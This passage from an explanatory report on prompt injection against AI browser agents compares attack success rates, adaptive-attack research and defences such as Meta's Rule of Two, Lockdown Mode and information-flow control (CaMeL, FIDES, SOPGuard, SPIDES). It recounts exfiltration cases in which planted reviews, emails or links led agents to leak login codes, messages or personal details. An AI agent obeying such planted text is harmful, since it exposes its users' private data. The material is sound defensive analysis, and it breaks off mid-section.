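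Red-teaming, or attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, continues after release, partly in public. The security company Gray Swan runs competitions in which people try to plant injections that work on leading models. It turns the best attempts into a benchmark with help from the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies. Developers also add fixed restrictions, such as OpenAI's check on web addresses and its optional Lockdown Mode, but these limit the damage whether or not the model resists.

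### What the developers have measured

When Anthropic first let a small group try Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it reported that the 123 attacks it tested succeeded 23.6% of the time with no mitigations (quoted in Willison, 2025). By the end of that year, it was reporting a success rate of about 1% with improved safeguards, measured against an adaptive attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work.

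The figures have not fallen steadily since then, partly because the tests keep changing. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported an attack success rate of about 31% for a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 before safeguards. The model was newer, but the rate was higher than the unprotected figure from the previous August, probably because the attacks had also improved.

The table gives results from September 2026. The Claude and Gemini figures come from Anthropic's system card, and the GPT-6 Astra figure comes from OpenAI's. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its system card.

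| Model | Test | Attempts per scenario | Adaptive attacks? | Injection safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 110 browser scenarios | 10 | No, developed against Opus 4.7 | Off | 2.64% of attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Same 110 scenarios | 10 | No, developed against Opus 4.7 | On (auto mode) | 0% of attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 desktop scenarios | 200 | Yes, tuned to these scenarios | Off | 0.07% of attempts |
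| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 desktop scenarios | 200 | Yes, tuned to these scenarios | On (probes) | 0.07% of attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | No, fixed set | Off | 1.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | No, fixed set | On | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | No, fixed set | Not stated | 9.2% within 15 attempts |

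Only the first two rows concern browsing. The Gray Swan benchmark covers coding, tool use and desktop control, so it is an indirect guide to how Atlas or Gemini in Chrome would handle a hostile web page. Its percentages give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works, so they are higher than a per-attempt rate would be. They also favour OpenAI slightly in one respect, because Astra had its safeguards on and Claude did not have its injection-specific ones, but Claude still did much better.

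In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of the GPT-Red-generated attacks planted in third-party content, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which covers the earlier model, notes that such scores are not breach rates. OpenAI's card gives no separate injection rate for browsing.

The most striking result is for Claude in the browser, where no attack succeeded with auto mode on. Anthropic arranged each scenario so that the agent was certain to meet the attack, and a program checked whether the injection had worked. With the safeguards off, attacks succeeded in 10 of the 110 scenarios, so the classifiers in auto mode stopped everything that had got past the model. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged them all to be of low severity.

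Finding no successful attacks in 110 scenarios does not rule out a low success rate. If such attacks worked in 2.7% of scenarios, a test of this size would still show no successes about one time in twenty, since $0.973^{110} \approx 0.05$. Repeating each attack ten times reduces this uncertainty only a little, because the repeats resemble one another. The attacks were also developed against an older model and had not been tuned to get past auto mode.

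When a separate classifier suspects that a request involves dangerous cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's products pass it to an older model. In the browser test with safeguards off, 11% of attempts were passed to Opus 4.8, and they accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. About one in six of these attempts succeeded, compared with under 1% of those that Fable 5.1 handled itself. The attempts that triggered the switch may have been harder, so the gap probably overstates the difference between the models, but a safeguard against one kind of misuse had still made the agent easier to hijack.

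Such results can go out of date quickly. In July 2026, Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In the September test, with safeguards off, the same model failed in seven of 110. Its Gray Swan score within 15 attempts also worsened, from the 2.0% The Decoder reported to 4.8%. Between the two Gray Swan results, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the part of the benchmark it reports and began counting answers from the older fallback models.

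Resistance to injection also doesn't cover leaks that happen without an attacker. OpenAI tested Astra on simulated office work, including email and browsing, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Every task could be completed safely. Astra's data exfiltration rate was 4.3%, down from 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With added instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate was 4.5%. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, so the rate should be lower in ordinary work.

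### Attackers who adapt

The most serious challenge to these figures comes from a paper whose fourteen authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, took twelve published defences and attacked each with methods adjusted to it. Some of the defences were meant for jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and others for prompt injection. They fall into four groups:

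- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. A third defence, RPO, adds specially optimised wording to the prompt.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign change the model itself so that it resists harmful requests or planted instructions.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are classifiers that scan text for attacks.
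- **Hidden checks.** Data Sentinel tests whether untrusted text stops a model from carrying out a secret instruction. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions, since the page must then be driving them.

Against each defence, the researchers repeatedly proposed an attack, scored how close it came to working, and used the score to produce a better one. Depending on the defence, they improved the attacks using the model's gradients (the mathematical signals used in training), reinforcement learning, or a search in which a language model rewrote the most promising attempts. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

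Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, although the majority had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations. PIGuard did better than the other filters, but attacks on it still succeeded 71% of the time. The human competitors beat every defence they faced.

These results undermine the use of a fixed set of old attacks as evidence of safety. Anthropic cites the paper for this point, warning that a model can do well on known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. The results do not give a failure rate for Atlas or Claude for Chrome. The paper tested defences one at a time, and many were research prototypes, whereas the commercial products combine several defences and are repeatedly retrained. The attackers also had a generous number of attempts.

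Anthropic's own card describes testing coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, using 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Shade's success rate against Opus 5 was 2.68% with safeguards off. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on a wider range of attacks, and its success rate was 90.93% against the same model and scenarios. The probes brought this down to 18.21%, but at least one attack succeeded in every scenario.

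Anthropic regards the stronger Shade as a stress test rather than a forecast, because Gray Swan had trained it on the scenarios used in the test, and real attackers seldom know the target's set-up or get hundreds of tries without someone noticing. Coding agents also face different attacks from browser agents. The argument about attackers' knowledge and number of tries is less convincing for a consumer browser, because anyone can subscribe to one and rehearse an attack on a copy of a popular shop's page, using their own account and an invented login code. The developer would have to notice the rehearsal, since the eventual victim might see only one attempt.

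The independent tests described earlier also indicate that well-placed injections may succeed more often than the developers' figures suggest. Atlas leaked data in about two-thirds of its SOPBench runs, though with an older model than Astra. Until someone tests Astra on pages where the injection fits the task as closely as it does in SOPBench, OpenAI's 99.79% is weak evidence about such cases.

### Small rates and repeated exposure

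A low attack success rate can still add up. If each hostile encounter has a probability $p$ of success and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ encounters is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each encounter carries an independent 1% risk, Anthropic's 2025 rate, the chance of at least one leak in 100 encounters is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, and it takes 1,000 encounters to reach 63% again. Better training is therefore useful because it delays a leak in proportion to the reduction in the rate, but any rate above zero eventually produces a leak if the encounters continue.

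The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful. In Anthropic's browser test, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, those 29 would have been spread over about 26 scenarios, but they fell in only 10. Some attacks worked repeatedly, and most never worked.

Figures for Opus 4.6 controlling a desktop show the same clustering. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 86% after ten tries. The actual figure was still only 78.6% after 200, because the attacker kept failing in the same scenarios.

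The 63% figure still holds if the encounters are new attacks rather than repeats. Suppose that one attack design in a hundred always works and the other ninety-nine never do. An agent that meets the same randomly chosen design 100 times has a 1% chance of being fooled, while one that meets 100 designs, each chosen at random, has a 63% chance. On the Gray Swan benchmark, which pools many different attacks, the success rate against Opus 5 rises from 0.4% on the first attempt to 4.8% within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, it would rise to about 5.8%, which is fairly close.

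Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web came from a few templates. This repetition probably helps users for now, because an agent that resists a template once will probably resist it again. But attackers also copy what works. Anthropic notes that someone can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows its instructions. Because many people use the same model, one successful injection could expose a large number of them on the same day.

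An attack success rate that is tolerable for one user can still cause regular incidents for the developer, because the number of encounters matters as much as the rate. If one page in 100,000 contained an injection, a user's agent would have to read about ten million randomly chosen pages to encounter 100 injections, and most of those would not target personal data. Maya may never encounter that many. But if a company's agents served a million people and each user had one serious encounter, a 1% success rate would mean 10,000 leaks.

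The developers do not claim to have closed the gap. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees difficult. PYMNTS likewise describes Anthropic's 1% as a meaningful risk. The developers aim to make attacks require more work. If an attacker needs weeks to find an injection, and monitoring and retraining block it a few days after its first use, stealing one-time codes from shoppers may stop being profitable.

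How much harder the layers make an attacker's task depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If a probe misses one attack in ten and an action classifier independently misses one in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both. In Anthropic's tests, the benefit of adding probes varied widely. Against the stronger Shade, they cut the attack success rate for Opus 5 by a factor of five, but for Sonnet 5 only from 19.47% to 15.76%. In the desktop test, they made no difference for Fable 5.1, although only two of 2,800 attempts had succeeded without them. Attacks that fool a model are sometimes the same ones a classifier misses, and multiplying the layers' separate failure rates then overstates the system's safety.

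OpenAI also compares prompt injection with the scams and social engineering that people face online. Nobody expects to eliminate those, and people use email anyway. The comparison is partly fair, since Kao and colleagues' human reviewers missed the planted instructions, and a human assistant doing Maya's errand might be fooled too. But copies of a model share its weaknesses, while a trick that fools one person may fail on another. Employers also add other safeguards to training staff to spot scams. For example, a bank that expects some employees to be deceived limits how much any one of them can transfer alone.

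## The view that some capabilities should not be combined

Some security researchers assume that an AI agent will sometimes obey a stranger, so they would never give it all the capabilities a thief needs. This restriction is like a bank's transfer limit, which works even if an employee is fooled. The best-known version of this view comes from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection".

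### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

An attacker can trick an agent into stealing private data if the agent can access that data, read text the attacker wrote, and send data out. Removing any one of these three capabilities prevents the theft.

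One tool can supply more than one of these capabilities. A mailbox contains private data, and anyone who knows the address can write to it. A logged-in browser supplies all three, so a web agent has the whole trifecta unless someone removes a capability.

Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web application security "95% is very much a failing grade". He later said the same of 99%, arguing that an attacker will find whatever gets through. A filter's score is an average over the attacks in a test, but a real attacker can keep trying until one works.

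Willison was answering an article in *The Economist* that compared AI models to the unreliable iron of Victorian England. Engineers of the time allowed for bad iron by overbuilding, and the article urged AI developers to think the same way. Developers make a similar case for layers of classifiers. Willison agrees that models are unpredictable but thinks redundancy is the wrong answer in security, because a computer system, unlike an iron structure, has to withstand attackers who search for its weakest point.

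His argument is convincing about guarantees, but a filter that stops 95% of attacks still means fewer victims.

### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta turned the idea into a design rule for developers. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
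- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

B and C are broader than Willison's versions. B also covers sensitive systems, such as a company's live servers, and C covers any change the agent can make, such as deleting a file or placing an order. If the planted review contained an instruction to cancel Maya's other orders and her agent followed it, no data would leak, so Willison's trifecta would not cover the problem. Meta's rule would cover it, but that rule also restricts more agents.

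Some tasks need all three properties in one session. Under Meta's rule, the agent may not then work autonomously. A person must approve what it does, or the developer must have "another reliable means of validation". Willison makes no such exception in his advice to people who combine tools themselves, and tells them to avoid the combination entirely.

Because the limit applies to each session, a developer can sometimes split the task between sessions. One session could read Maya's mailbox, without being able to write anywhere, and report the order number. After she checked it, a second session that had never seen the mailbox could fill in the return form. The planted review could then no longer expose her login code, but it could still expose her home address if the second session was signed in to her shop account.

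Meta also lets an agent change its properties during a session, provided that an attack can't proceed from A through B to C. For example, an agent might browse the open web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems.

Meta's examples show the drawback of each choice. A travel assistant that searches the web and holds a customer's details must get confirmation for every booking or deposit. A research assistant can browse the web and fill in forms, but its browser starts without the user's saved sessions. A coding agent can change internal systems quickly, but only if the developer filters everything it reads by author.

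The rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, so an agent that complied with it could still overshare. Meta also accepts that the rule will suit some popular uses poorly, such as background tasks where nobody is present to approve anything. It is researching AI overseers that could give the approval instead, but these would be probabilistic guardrails and would bring back the failure rates that the rule was meant to avoid.

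### Taking away the private data

The simplest way to remove private data is to browse logged out. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode in ChatGPT Atlas, in which the agent did not use the browser's existing cookies or log in to any account without the user's specific approval. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since moved Atlas's agent features into the ChatGPT app and set August 9, 2026 as the browser's closing date.

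The nearest current equivalent is ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the cloud browser doesn't use the tabs, history, saved passwords, cookies or sign-ins from the user's own browser. But users can sign in to sites in the cloud browser, and it keeps its own signed-in sessions. After a few tasks, it could have access to much of the data the separation was supposed to protect.

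Anthropic recommends using its browser extension, now called Claude in Chrome, in a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* also strongly advises against using the extension on sites that contain other people's personal information. Taken literally, this advice rules out almost any mailbox, including Maya's.

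Developers can also block whole categories of site. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic barred the extension from financial services and pirated content, as eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reported. By late November 2026, Anthropic's safety page listed adult and pirated content as blocked and financial sites as requiring only permission. Another Anthropic help page still listed banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges as blocked by default.

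A block like this works regardless of what the model decides, but only for sites on the list, and Anthropic says it has probably missed some. The bigger gap is webmail, which none of these categories includes. Banks and clinics email their customers, so an agent that can't open a bank's site may still find a good deal of financial information in the inbox.

According to its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Anthropic also forbids Claude to make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete anything, even with the user's permission. If the shop charged for a return label, Maya would have to pay for it herself.

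The same list forbids "completing instructions from emails or web content". Fixed code can recognise a payment page fairly well, but it can't enforce this ban, because the labels on a return form are also instructions from web content. Enforcing it requires judging which instructions are part of the user's task, so in practice the ban is a probabilistic guardrail.

### Restricting what the agent reads

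An agent can keep its access to private data if attackers cannot send it text. Meta's example is an email assistant that processes messages only from trusted senders, such as close friends. For browsing, Anthropic advises users to begin with sites they trust and avoid those with content from unknown users. It also lets companies limit Claude to a list of approved sites. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the browser asks before it uses a new website, unless the user has already allowed that host or chosen a looser setting.

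Willison considers untrusted content a hard capability to remove, because attackers have so many ways to put text in front of a model. Approving a site also means accepting whatever strangers have written on it. Maya would certainly approve the shop, whose page contains the planted review.

A filter on her mailbox is more promising. Her agent needs messages from only one company, so the software could hide the rest. It would have to hide their subject lines too, since those can contain a login code or a prompt injection.

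### Closing the exits

Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three capabilities to restrict without making a system much less useful. Vendors have fixed almost all the leaks he has catalogued, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave.

A redirect from a trusted site can bypass a list of trusted domains if the software checks only the first domain.

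A trusted domain can also deliver data to an attacker without any redirect. Willison has collected several cases:

- Superhuman, an email assistant, trusted a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. A hostile email got the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of private messages to the attacker's form.
- Anthropic's Cowork allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, where an attacker with an account could collect a victim's files.
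- Salesforce trusted a domain whose registration had lapsed. Researchers registered it and received customer data.

OpenAI's check on web addresses, announced on January 28, 2026, looks up the exact address in an independent crawler's index, so OpenAI doesn't have to decide which sites deserve trust. If the address isn't there, the user may see a warning that the link is unverified and might include information from the conversation, and can then decide whether to open it. OpenAI also worried that a rigid list of approved sites would produce frequent false alarms and teach people to click through them.

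The check covers only leaks through the address itself, and it doesn't completely stop those. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, calls the check a significant improvement but points out that an agent can still reveal small amounts of data by which public addresses it loads. The blog's author reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023. Even a small leak matters for short secrets such as login codes. OpenAI also has to add the check to each of its products, and an earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps.

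A similar weakness affected Claude's web-fetch tool, which loads pages during ordinary chats. The private data at risk includes Claude's memories of earlier conversations. Willison (2026) explained in July that the tool was supposed to load only addresses that the user had entered or a companion search tool had returned, not addresses Claude had composed.

A researcher, Ayush Paul, found that the tool also accepted links on pages it had already fetched. A hostile site could therefore supply links, and the ones Claude followed would reveal information it had about the user. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages but paid no bounty, saying it had already identified the problem internally.

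The hard-coded rule had worked as written, but it allowed too much. In September 2025, Anthropic's developer documentation listed links from earlier fetches as permitted and warned of residual risk, as Willison noted at the time. Withdrawing that permission made the tool less useful, since much of browsing is following links. It also showed the advantage of a fixed rule, because no rewording of the attack could restore the permission. Retraining a model against an attack does not guarantee that a reworded version will fail.

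### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode blocks many ways for data to leave ChatGPT. The company launched it on February 13, 2026 for organisations on its enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and began extending it to personal accounts on June 4. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the setting as optional, intended for people such as executives and security teams, and unnecessary for most users.

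In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only cached pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists the other restrictions. Agent mode and Deep Research stop working. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis or retrieve images from the web, and users can't give code written in its Canvas workspace network access. On personal accounts, the setting also restricts connected apps and makes shopping agents unavailable.

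It does not prevent an injection from arriving in a cached page or an uploaded file, where it can still distort the answer. Memory, file uploads and conversation sharing work as before, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, keeps its network access. In company workspaces, administrators choose which apps stay connected, and OpenAI advises them against letting an app write anywhere an attacker might be able to read.

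A user can also switch the setting off for a single chat. This makes the setting less inconvenient, but people will be most tempted to switch it off when they want an agent to use their accounts.

Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because it relies on fixed mechanisms rather than on another AI model that an attacker could fool. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users from a determined attacker.

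Blocking the routes through which data can leak works only if the developer knows all of them. OpenAI does not promise that Lockdown Mode prevents every leak, and researchers found a way past it. Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* credits the security company Check Point with the discovery. The leak ran through previews in the desktop app, and OpenAI fixed it on September 18, 2026. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, the flaw exposed a user's entire chat history.

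### Maya's errand under each restriction

The table applies the restrictions to Maya's return, assuming that each works as designed and is the only guardrail in place.

| Restriction | Can the agent complete the return? | Can the planted review expose her data? |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out browsing | No, it can't open her mail or shop account | No, the agent has no account data |
| Blocked site categories | Yes, mail and shopping are not blocked | Yes |
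| Approved sites only | Yes, if she approves both sites | Yes, the review is on an approved site |
| Only the shop's emails, and no customer reviews | Yes | No, the agent never reads the review |
| OpenAI's URL check | Yes, perhaps with a warning | Yes, through the question box |
| Lockdown Mode | No, agent mode is off | No |
| Rule of Two | Yes, with supervision | Only if the supervisor misses it |

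Logged-out browsing and Lockdown Mode make the errand impossible. Maya could still get part of it done by finding the order number herself and having a logged-out agent fill in a return form that needs no account. The agent would then know only what she had told it, but she would have done the tedious half of the job.

The URL check might produce a warning for the personal return links that shops often send customers. No crawler has found these links, so the software can't distinguish them from addresses carrying stolen data.

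Hiding the reviews seems like the best option, since it stops this attack and still lets the agent complete the errand. But it requires software that can separate the shop's text from its customers' text, and the browser has no general way to do that because both arrive from the same origin.

### Withholding the agents

If a task needs all three capabilities and no restriction is suitable, one answer is to withhold the product. When the University of Washington announced the seven-browser study, David Kohlbrenner said, "Browser agents aren't ready for the public." He thinks even a fairly savvy user should not trust an agent with a browser that holds email or bank credentials, although he acknowledges that the products may improve.

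The announcement also says there is no clear way to solve the problems while keeping the browsers' capabilities. Firefox's AI Mode was the least risky product tested and the most limited. Kohlbrenner's colleague Franziska Roesner blamed competitive pressure for the early releases. Willison had reached a similar position in October 2025, when he called the risks "insurmountably high" and said he would wait until security researchers had tested the products very thoroughly.

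Some of the evidence behind this warning is dated. The researchers completed their full attack only on Atlas, and developers have since reported much lower attack success rates. But the new browser in ChatGPT's desktop app can also log in to accounts, so the combination that worried the researchers remains. OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some network features and argues that users should be able to choose whether to use them with private data. That is reasonable for users who understand the risk, but Maya can't learn from a short label that a product review might cause her login code to be published.

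A stronger reply is that a useful assistant needs all three capabilities. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that people want agents to read their data, understand outside information and act on it. He calls the resulting exposure "the architectural cost of usefulness" and says that pilot projects have failed because their agents were too constrained to be useful. For example, a strict list of permitted destinations stops an agent from doing research.

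McKerchar accepts that attackers will sometimes take control of the model, and he wants companies to limit the damage with controls outside it. These include keeping passwords away from the agent, monitoring its traffic and requiring approval for irreversible actions. He notes that the best-known attacks are still research demonstrations, but cites Google's finding that malicious injection attempts on public web pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

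His reply is persuasive for companies, which often have the staff and network tools to do this. Maya has neither, so she depends on whatever controls her browser's developer builds in. One existing control is a 1Password integration that lets Claude sign in to a site without the password or one-time code entering its context. It wouldn't protect the code in Maya's inbox, which her agent could still read while looking for the order number.

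## The view that data flows should be enforced outside the model

Some researchers share Willison's assumption that a stranger's text will sometimes fool the model, but they would let the agent keep all three capabilities in the trifecta and control where the data goes. Fixed code records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and checks that record before the browser carries out an action. Maya's agent could read her login code and the planted review, and even decide to post the login code, but the software would block the post.

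This technique is called information-flow control, and it is much older than language models.

### From security classes to AI agents

In the 1970s, most computer systems controlled who could open a file but not where its contents went afterwards. A program with permission to read a secret file could copy it into a public one. Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), proposed assigning every piece of data to a security class and stating which classes may flow into which. A value computed from several pieces of data belongs to a class that combines all of theirs. If $\oplus$ combines classes and $\to$ means "may flow to", a program may write a value computed from data of classes $A_1, \dots, A_n$ into a place of class $B$ only if

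$$A_1 \oplus A_2 \oplus \dots \oplus A_n \to B$$

For example, if only Maya and her clinic may read one message, and only Maya and her employer may read another, then only Maya may read a summary of both. Denning showed that when such rules are consistent, the classes form a mathematical structure called a lattice. A sequence of permitted steps then never adds up to a forbidden flow, so software can check a program one step at a time.

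Denning also distinguished explicit flows from implicit ones. Copying a secret is an explicit flow. An implicit flow occurs when a secret affects what a program does, so an observer can infer the secret from the program's behaviour. The agent that registered its user for an event through a trade union leaked the user's membership by an implicit flow.

Language models are hard to fit into this scheme, because everything in the context can influence everything the model writes. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) suggested dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, passes material between them.

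To summarise an email, the privileged model requests the latest message, and the controller stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to show VAR2 to the user. The privileged model handles only the names, so instructions in the email never reach it. As an exception, Willison allowed the privileged model to see an answer that code can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

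He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through would undo the protection.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness, which Willison (2025) explained in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to extract Bob's email address from some meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can get the model to return a different address. The privileged model, which is given only a variable name, then follows its original plan and sends the document to that address.

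DeepMind's system, CaMeL, has the privileged model write its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. It can apply a rule such as "send email only to a trusted address", and ask the user if the address came from a doubtful source. The CaMeL researchers did not consider prompt injection solved. Somebody has to write and maintain the rules, and users who receive too many approval requests may start agreeing to everything.

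A web agent often can't plan every step in advance, because its next step depends on what the page shows. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that lets the model choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. FIDES gives each item an integrity label, which records whether an untrusted source could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. The model's context also has a label, which combines the restrictions on everything the model has read so far.

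Tracking labels in this way can quickly stop an agent from doing its job. Once it reads one stranger's email, its whole context becomes untrusted, and the software blocks any important action. Costa and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. The checks cut an ordinary agent's completion rate on the chat tasks from 93% to 20%. FIDES avoids part of this loss by keeping an item in a variable, hidden from the model, if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. It completed 48% of the chat tasks under the same checks.

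FIDES can also limit a quarantined model's answer to yes or no. An attacker may still make the answer wrong, but has almost no room to fit an injection into it. With the checks on, no injection in the test caused a forbidden action, compared with 152 that did against the unprotected agent. The test used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but the security result depended on the checks, not on the model's ability to resist injections.

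In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature of its developer toolkit, Agent Framework. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that the software treats results from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets a label loses the protection. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a more permissive design, in which a sub-agent that has read untrusted text may still use tools if its label permits the particular call.

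These designs don't fit browsers well. FIDES relies on tools with known effects, such as sending an email, but a click in a browser may follow a link or delete an account. A web page also comes with very little information about who wrote which part, and the only label every page already has is its origin.

### SOPGuard and the limits of origins

Wang and colleagues, whose SOPBench tests found frequent leaks between sites, also built a guardrail that uses origins as labels. SOPGuard adds five components to an agentic browser:

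1. **Label database.** It stores the data that the agent has read or produced, along with the origins it came from.
2. **Labelling.** When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard attaches the page's origin to the text.
3. **Label propagation.** When the agent produces something new, such as a summary, the result inherits the origins of the data behind it.
4. **Detection.** Before the agent writes on a page, SOPGuard compares the origins of the text with the origin of the page.
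5. **User confirmation.** If any of them differ, SOPGuard pauses the action and asks the user to approve or deny it.

Label propagation is the weak point, because fixed code can't determine which earlier passages went into a summary. Attaching the origin of every page visited would be safe but would cause constant false alarms. SOPGuard instead has the agent's own model identify the passages it used, which makes the guardrail partly probabilistic. With data from up to ten origins, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored at least 0.955 out of 1 for overlap with human annotations of the sources. An attacker could still try to make the model identify the wrong source. When Wang and colleagues tested such adaptive attacks, the violation rate rose only slightly, though they acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

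On the standard SOPBench attacks, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero. It made tasks take 2% to 6% longer and had no detectable effect on how many the agent completed.

On Maya's errand, SOPGuard would interrupt the transfer of the order number, which she asked for, and miss the leak of her home address within the shop's site, as would any check that only compares origins. If the planted review got the agent to post her login code, SOPGuard would interrupt, and she could refuse. But its pop-up identifies a transfer by its two origins, which are the same for the code as for the order number.

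In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a leak within a single site, a simulated social network. A private message told the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into the user's public profile. SOPGuard allowed the transfer, and the agent published the address in all 25 runs.

### How SPIDES labels a page

SPIDES adapts the FIDES approach to browsers. It labels individual parts of a page, so a shop's own instructions and a customer's review can have different labels even though they share an origin. Each label is a pair $(I, R)$. The integrity label $I$ is Trusted if the site's operator vouches for the content, and Untrusted otherwise. The reader set $R$ lists who may receive the content, which can include the user and any number of web origins. The reader set of public content includes everyone.

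Maya would keep a list of sites whose operators she trusts, and she should have accounts only on those. The operators label parts of their pages in the code. A part without its own label takes the label of the part that encloses it, and if there is no label to take, SPIDES treats the part as trusted and public. On all other sites, SPIDES ignores labels and treats everything as untrusted and public.

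The shop would mark its return form as trusted and public, each customer review as untrusted, and Maya's address as readable only by her and the shop. An advert in a frame from another company would count as untrusted unless Maya had listed that company too.

The harness also keeps a label for the agent's context, $(I_{ctx}, R_{ctx})$, which starts as trusted and public. Before the agent sees a page, SPIDES hides each item whose label $(I, R)$ satisfies

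$$(I_{ctx} = \text{Trusted} \ \text{and} \ I = \text{Untrusted}) \quad \text{or} \quad R_{ctx} \not\subseteq R$$

In words, it hides an item if reading it would make a trusted context untrusted, or if the item has a narrower readership than the context. The agent sees a placeholder such as "var_2" instead. It can use a placeholder in three ways:

- It can put the placeholder into an action, such as typing in a form, and the harness fills in the real value. The agent never sees it.
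- It can send the placeholder to an isolated model with a question. This model reads the real value but has no tools, and the harness stores its answer behind a new placeholder.
- It can reveal the value with a tool called inspect_variable.

Revealing a value tightens the context's label. If the value is untrusted, the context becomes untrusted. The context's reader set also shrinks to the readers that it shares with the value:

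$$R_{ctx} \leftarrow R_{ctx} \cap R$$

If the agent reads Maya's address into its context, for instance, which only Maya and the shop may see, then only they may read the context. If it then reads something that only Maya and her webmail provider may see, only Maya may read the context. The context's label never becomes less restrictive during a task, because anything the agent has read might influence a later action.

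### Two policies for browser actions

SPIDES checks the labels against two policies. **Trusted Action** holds if neither the agent's context nor the input to the proposed action contains untrusted information. It keeps strangers from influencing what the agent does with the user's accounts. **Permitted Flow** holds if the destination is a permitted reader of everything that the action could disclose. For a destination with origin $o$, this means

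$$o \in R_{ctx} \cap R_{arg}$$

where $R_{arg}$ is the set of readers shared by all the hidden values in the action's input.

Which policy applies depends on the action and on whether the user trusts the site:

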